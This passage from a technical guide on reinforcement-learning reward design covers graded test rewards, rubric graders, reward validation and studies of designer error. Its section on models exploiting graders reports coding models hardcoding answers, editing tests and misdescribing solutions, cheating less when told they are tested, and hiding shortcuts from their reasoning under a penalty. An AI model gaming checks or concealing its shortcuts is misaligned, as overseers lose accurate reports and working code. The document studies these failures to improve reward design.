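Programs that pass only some of the tests also get feedback in proportion to the share they pass. Without this addition, the scale can discourage difficult attempts. Suppose a serious attempt passes every test with probability p and otherwise crashes, while a stub that always returns the same value runs but fails. The attempt has the higher expected reward only if

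p − 0.6(1 − p) > −0.3

which means that p must exceed 0.19. On harder problems, the model earns more by submitting the stub. Credit for each passed test makes partly correct programs worthwhile, but the stub also collects some if a few tests happen to expect the value it returns.

*Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares graded and all-or-nothing rewards for an agent that rewrites the prompts of a code-writing model. In one illustration, the code scores 0, then 0.67, then 1 as the prompt improves. An all-or-nothing reward would give the second version 0. Agents trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned more slowly and less stably.

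Running tests also takes time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five types of reward and finds that training is faster and converges earlier with the types that don't run the code. Earlier convergence isn't evidence that the programs are better, though, because only running the code checks directly whether it works.

### Rubrics and written principles

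Many requirements on an answer are hard to test automatically. A designer can list them as criteria in a rubric, assign points to each, and have a second language model, the grader, decide which ones an answer meets.

A language model can also write the list. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) does this for small apps. Its prompt instructs the model to split an expanded version of the request into requirements that can be checked separately, give evidence from the text for each, and add nothing the text doesn't state. Each requirement gets one of three roles: an essential part of the app, a rule the app must follow, or a matter of display. The instruction to add nothing keeps the model from inventing requirements at this stage, but anything wrongly added when the request was expanded would remain.

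Suppose a user asks for a tip calculator. The designer assigns ten points, and the grader marks two versions of the app.

| Requirement | Role | Points | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field for the bill and buttons for the tip | Essential part | 3 | Met | Met |
| Total equals the bill plus the tip | Rule | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Negative bills cause an error message | Rule | 2 | Not met | Met |
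| Total in large type | Display | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Selected button changes colour | Display | 1 | Not met | Met |

App A scores 0.6 and App B scores 0.7, although App B gets the total wrong, because a weighted sum trades criteria off at fixed rates. The designer can instead give no points unless the app has its essential parts and calculates the total correctly. App A then keeps its 0.6, and App B gets 0. A similar rule fixed the search agent in *What Broke & Why*. Such rules make the reward sparser, so they work best once the model sometimes meets the main requirements.

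The grader's mistakes weaken the incentive to meet a requirement. Let w be the points for a criterion, f the probability that the grader accepts an answer that doesn't meet it, and g the probability that the grader rejects one that does. Meeting the requirement then raises the expected score by

w(1 − f − g)

With w = 3, f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the gain is 2.1 points. But f depends on how the answer looks. If the grader passes 90% of answers that merely claim to meet the criterion, f rises to 0.9 for those answers and the gain falls to 0. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including such claims, so a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained against it.

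A written principle, such as "be honest about uncertainty", is broader than a rubric criterion. The grader can score each answer against the principle or choose the better of two answers. A reward model can learn from these choices with the same formula that VLM-PBRS uses for pairs of images. But the resulting score usually serves as the reward itself, so the shaping guarantee doesn't limit the damage from the grader's errors.

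### Models that exploit their graders

Automatic tests have loopholes too. A coding agent may write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or change the test files if it has access to them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures how often current models take such shortcuts on honeypots, which are tasks designed to tempt them into cheating. On one honeypot, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and the newer Fable 5.2 in 34%. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%.

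Across all the honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, by moving work outside the function that the grader measured and tailoring its optimisations to the test data. peralice calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days of work. If they hold up, a low rate of cheating on obvious honeypots doesn't show that a model won't exploit flaws in a real grader.

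Some runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked honest at first, so peralice suspected a fault in the grader. But the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference mattered. A grader that relied on the description would have accepted the solution.

### A penalty on the wrong observable

A score can also measure the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. The model was required not to take shortcuts, but the penalty also depended on whether it wrote about them.

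Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on the model of that name, estimates the effect from a small training run that was separate from any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

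The penalty appeared to work when judged by the reasoning alone, but the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, not training in general, made the model stop mentioning shortcuts.

The three figures also allow a rough estimate of how the shortcuts changed. Suppose shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there would be 126, with 46 silent and 80 open. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, so the 61% drop in telltale words would mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts.

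The designer can avoid this by basing the reward only on the solution. The model's reasoning then remains useful as a separate measure of compliance, because the model has less incentive to hide anything in it.

Designers can also detect shortcuts from signals inside the network. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it in real time. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input instead of its text. If a designer added the probe's output to the reward, though, training could favour shortcuts that the probe misses, just as the penalty on reasoning favoured shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

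## Testing a reward before and after training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before training by working out a few returns by hand. Other faults appear only in a trained agent's behavior. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the eight manual checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Several of the steps below come from those checks.

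### Ranking a handful of runs

The first step is to write down a few runs, from good to bad, and rank them by the specification and then by return. Suppose the warehouse cart's draft reward is 10 for delivery, −1 for every step, −3 for hitting a shelf and −0.5 for every step of movement during an alarm. The bay is ten steps away, a six-step alarm sounds on every trip, and the time limit is 30 steps. The table ranks four runs by the specification, under which breaking a hard requirement is worse than not delivering. Returns are undiscounted.

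| Run | Draft | Larger penalties | Speed paid on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits out the alarm, delivers at step 16 | −6 | −6 | 17 |
| Waits out the alarm, takes a detour, delivers at step 20 | −10 | −10 | 15 |
| Stays parked until the time limit | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Drives through the alarm, clips a shelf, delivers at step 8 | −4 | −20 | −155 |

The draft reward ranks the worst run first. That run takes eight fewer steps than the best run, which is worth 8 points, and its violations subtract only 6.

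Raising the two penalties to 10 and 2 moves the run down to third place, still above staying parked. The parked cart loses a point per step until time runs out, so its return depends on the time limit, which is unrelated to how well it behaved. The last column fixes this by rewarding speed only on delivery. A cart that delivers receives 10 plus ten times its speed score, which is (30 − steps)/20, limited to the range 0 to 1. It loses 25 for every collision and every forbidden step. A run without violations now returns at least 0, and a run with any violation returns at most 20 − 25 = −5, so every run that breaks a hard requirement ranks below every run that doesn't.

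Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking. Four runs make six pairs. The draft gets three of them wrong and scores 0, the version with larger penalties gets one wrong and scores 0.67, and the last version scores 1. Swapping the first two runs would also give 0.67, though that mistake is far less serious, because all pairs count equally. The designer should therefore check which pairs disagree as well as the score.

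A small set of varied runs can be enough to test a reward. In a small grid game, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. They collected the runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. Programs can apply the same test to rewards written by language models. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the CARD system keeps runs from earlier rounds and, before any agent trains on a new reward, checks whether that reward ranks the successful runs above the failures.

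The runs should also cover different environments, and the ones that look hardest aren't always the most useful. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes a method that searches for environments that expose a faulty reward, which worked better than choosing them by difficulty. In one such environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the reward led the agent to crash.

### Prices and gambles

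The next step is to work out the trade-offs that the weights imply. In the draft, a collision carries the same penalty as three steps, so clipping a shelf increases the total reward whenever it saves more than three steps. Moving during an alarm is penalized half as much per step as waiting, so the agent does best by never waiting.

Ranking single runs can't settle how large a penalty should be. Penalties of 25 and 25,000 put the four runs in the same order, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same preferences. Comparing gambles over runs can distinguish penalties that rank single runs identically. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a car 10 for a successful trip, 0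 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. That order is right, but a car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the parked car's 0.

To find the risk that a reward accepts, the designer solves for the probability of success p at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

p × success + (1 − p) × failure = safe option

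With the repaired reward, a good delivery returns 17, a collision that ends the trip returns −25 and parking returns 0. Driving and parking therefore break even when p, the probability of a good delivery, is 25/42, or about 0.6. Driving has the higher expected return even if the cart crashes on nearly 40% of its trips. If the acceptable rate is one crash in 1,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 17,000. A penalty that large could keep an untrained cart from moving, so a constraint is a better way to enforce the rule about shelves.

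These calculations must use the rewards the agent actually receives. Knox warns about clipping, where the training program limits rewards to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

Knox also recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the expected return is minus the average time to the goal. A similar-looking reward gives 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step, so its return is minus the number of wrong steps. This reward fails if someone moves the goal or if the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there.

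### Loops, discounting and the last state

To look for loops, the designer lists every event that earns a positive reward and checks whether the agent can undo it and earn the reward again. If so, the designer adds up the rewards over one cycle, including any negative ones, to see whether the agent gains from repeating it. In the repaired reward, only delivery earns a positive reward, and it ends the episode, so the agent cannot gain from a loop.

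The designer then recalculates the returns with the discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. At γ = 0.99, the first two runs return 14.6 and 12.4, so their order doesn't change. Discounting also can't make a violation worthwhile, because violations never come after the delivery, and the delivery reward therefore shrinks at least as much as the penalty.

If the reward includes potential-based shaping, the designer calculates each run's return with and without it. For runs that begin in the same state, the difference should be −Φ(s₀). With a potential of minus the distance to the bay, that is 10 for all four runs. A different value suggests that the terminal potential is nonzero or that the shaping term and the return use different discount factors.

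Shaping can change the ranking of runs that start in different states. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for tasks that never end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the runs share the same distribution of starting states. Suppose one cart starts ten squares from the bay and has a return of 15, and another starts four squares away and has a return of 17. Shaping adds 10 to the first return and 4 to the second, which reverses their order. The designer can avoid this problem by ranking runs by the primary reward alone or comparing only runs with a common start.

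### Proving properties of a reward

A few runs can miss a fault that a systematic search would find. Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018), in *MoVEMo*, use a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in every state that a model can reach. Their method has four steps:

1. The designer models each goal as a state machine whose states determine the reward.
2. The designer writes the properties that the reward should have as temporal logic formulas. The model checker UPPAAL tests them on all inputs in the model and produces a counterexample if one fails.
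3. A program translates the machines into a monitor, which runs beside the agent and calculates its rewards.
4. The monitor records which states the agent visits.

One test of this approach used a racing simulator, with goals such as staying in the middle of the road, driving at 100 km/h on straight stretches and avoiding damage. The model had six machines with 21 states in total. One property required the speed reward to be negative if the car was more than 10 km/h off its target speed on a straight. Another required the total reward to be positive if the car was undamaged, in the middle of the road and close to its target speed.

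A proof covers only the formula the designer wrote. The formula for the first property applies only to cars that are too slow, so it allows a positive reward at 150 km/h. The printed formula for the second property requires the speed error to be below 10 and the car to be more than 10 km/h too slow. If both conditions refer to the same difference, no state meets both, and the formula is true for any reward. This may be a misprint, but a model checker would still accept such a formula. A designer can catch the problem by also using the checker to test whether both conditions can hold at once.

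The proof also covers only the model. The designer has to divide continuous signals such as speed into steps, and the proof can miss a fault that falls between two steps. The translation into a monitor and the sensors both have to be correct.

The largest gap is that both example properties concern the reward at one moment, while the agent maximises the return, which is the total reward over a run. The cart's draft reward would pass a similar test, because a step that breaks a rule always earns less than the same step without the violation, but the worst run still has the highest total. A designer could close part of this gap by adding a running total to the model and checking that no run with a violation ends above 0. Even then, the proof would not show which policy the agent will learn.

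Mallozzi and colleagues report that the model checker helped them find and fix mistakes in their reward. Without opponents on the track, agents trained on the corrected reward needed an average of 146 episodes to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 303 for an earlier reward. With opponents, they needed 926 episodes, compared with 1,313 with the earlier reward, but were stuck 37% of the time instead of 30%. The two rewards differ in many ways, so these figures don't show how much the checking contributed.

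### What to record during training

Once training starts, the program should log every component of the reward separately, because a rising total can hide a term that is getting worse. Knox recommends plotting the return with and without shaping on the same graph. If the first keeps rising while the second falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards and getting worse at the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined eight papers with shaped rewards in detail, and none separated the shaping from the task reward, which this comparison requires.

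The designer also needs a compliance measure, which counts or scores violations and is never part of the reward. Examples include the violation counts in the smart factory and the metric used to assess HPRS. For the cart, a designer could record the share of boxes delivered, steps per delivery, collisions per 1,000 trips and forbidden steps per alarm. Keeping these four numbers separate avoids reintroducing the trade-offs of a weighted sum.

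*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that an agent can score well on a trusted reward and still behave badly. It compares systems in which language models write and revise rewards, and judges the trained agents by the reference reward that comes with each environment. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies reached more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts earned about as much by hopping backwards and by rocking in place, so the reference reward itself was flawed. In another task, where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

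Watching videos of the agent doesn't replace measurement. Human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks, where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a compliance measure for a care robot has to record contact force directly, because viewers can't measure it from a video.

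A compliance measure is an independent check on the reward only while nobody optimises for it. A designer who keeps revising the reward until the collision count looks good is indirectly training the agent on that count. Designers can reduce this problem by reserving some test situations, or one whole measure, for the final evaluation.

### Tracing a symptom to its fault

After a first successful training run, the designer can remove the reward term for one requirement at a time and train again. If violations of that requirement rise, the term was affecting the agent's behavior. If nothing changes, the term may be redundant or too small, or the simulator may never create a situation in which breaking the requirement would earn more reward. Varying each weight, for example to a third and to three times its value, shows how close it is to a point where the agent's behavior changes sharply.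 Both tests need several training runs per setting, since results also vary by chance.

When an agent misbehaves, the designer first has to find out whether the reward or the learning is at fault. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests changing the bad run just enough to remove the misbehaviour, then comparing the returns of the original and corrected runs. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the misbehaviour. If the corrected run scores higher, the agent probably hasn't learned the best policy yet, and the designer should change the exploration or the shaping rather than the task reward.

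| Symptom | Likely fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises but violations don't fall | A requirement is missing or too cheap | The prices implied by the weights |
| Shaped return rises while primary return falls | The guidance changes the task | Whether shaping adds the same amount to every run from one start |
| Agent circles or goes back and forth | A loop pays | The total reward for one lap |
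| Agent stands still | Penalties are too large for an untrained agent, or waiting earns reward | The returns of a parked run and a clumsy attempt |
| Agent ends episodes early | The remaining steps have a negative return, or the terminal potential isn't zero | The return from stopping now and from finishing |
| One component dominates the total | Its range or duration outweighs its intended weight | Each component's total over an episode |
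| Removing a requirement changes nothing | It is redundant, too weak or never tested | A situation in which breaking it saves time |
| Return stays flat although good runs rank first | The reward is too sparse | How often an untrained agent earns anything |
| Reward works with only one algorithm | The designer has fitted the reward to that algorithm | A second algorithm and another learning rate |

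### How often people get rewards wrong

Most designers find their rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward until they like the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight groups that described their process had worked this way. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the 24 experts had done the same.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. 83% of the submitted rewards made the right policy optimal when the food and water were close together, but only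 47% did when they were far apart.

One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. By a rough calculation, this works only when the food is close to the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 per step. If it leaves to eat, it gains an extra 0.5 for every step of eating but loses 0.55 for every thirsty step on the way back. With the food three steps away, it can expect about 7.3 steps of eating and 2.7 thirsty steps, a net gain of about 2.2. With the food nine steps away, it can expect about 3.9 steps of eating and 6.1 thirsty steps, a net loss of about 1.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and remain hungry.

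This mistake fits the way most participants worked. In the study, 83% chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Calculating the returns of a few runs corrects this habit by showing the designer those totals.

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy case, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test of overfitting, because the earlier reward only had to do better with one of the three. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. It ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did over all of training, and the rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. *Reward (Mis)design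 for Autonomous Driving* accepts trial and error for tuning separate shaping rewards, and for correcting the task reward when an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task is.

People without training in AI make mistakes even when they don't have to choose numbers. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) showed 15 people videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to specify each task both as a list of goals and as a table of rewards. They got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong. Many listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Five other participants, who saw new videos showing which facts had stopped being true, got 27% of the goals and 33% of the rewards wrong. The wording of a specification therefore needs testing too.

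The alignment coefficient helps experts choose between finished rewards. Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 runs from the same grid game and asked them to pick the better of two rewards. They picked correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it, and their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The ranking came from the game's own score, so it had none of the errors a person might make in ranking the runs.

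Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asking 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the second group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small. The second group's average and standard error imply that one person's reward produced landings in almost every test and the other four people's rewards in almost none.

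Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also let a program learn the reward from the ranked pairs. The program replaces the count of correct pairs with a smooth function of the difference in return, which an algorithm can improve in small steps. On the lander and two simulated robots, the learned rewards did at least as well as those from the standard method.

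Intuition is also an unreliable guide to improving the design process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 ways of refining the loop in which a language model revises a reward, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent that had earned the most reward during training instead of the last version.
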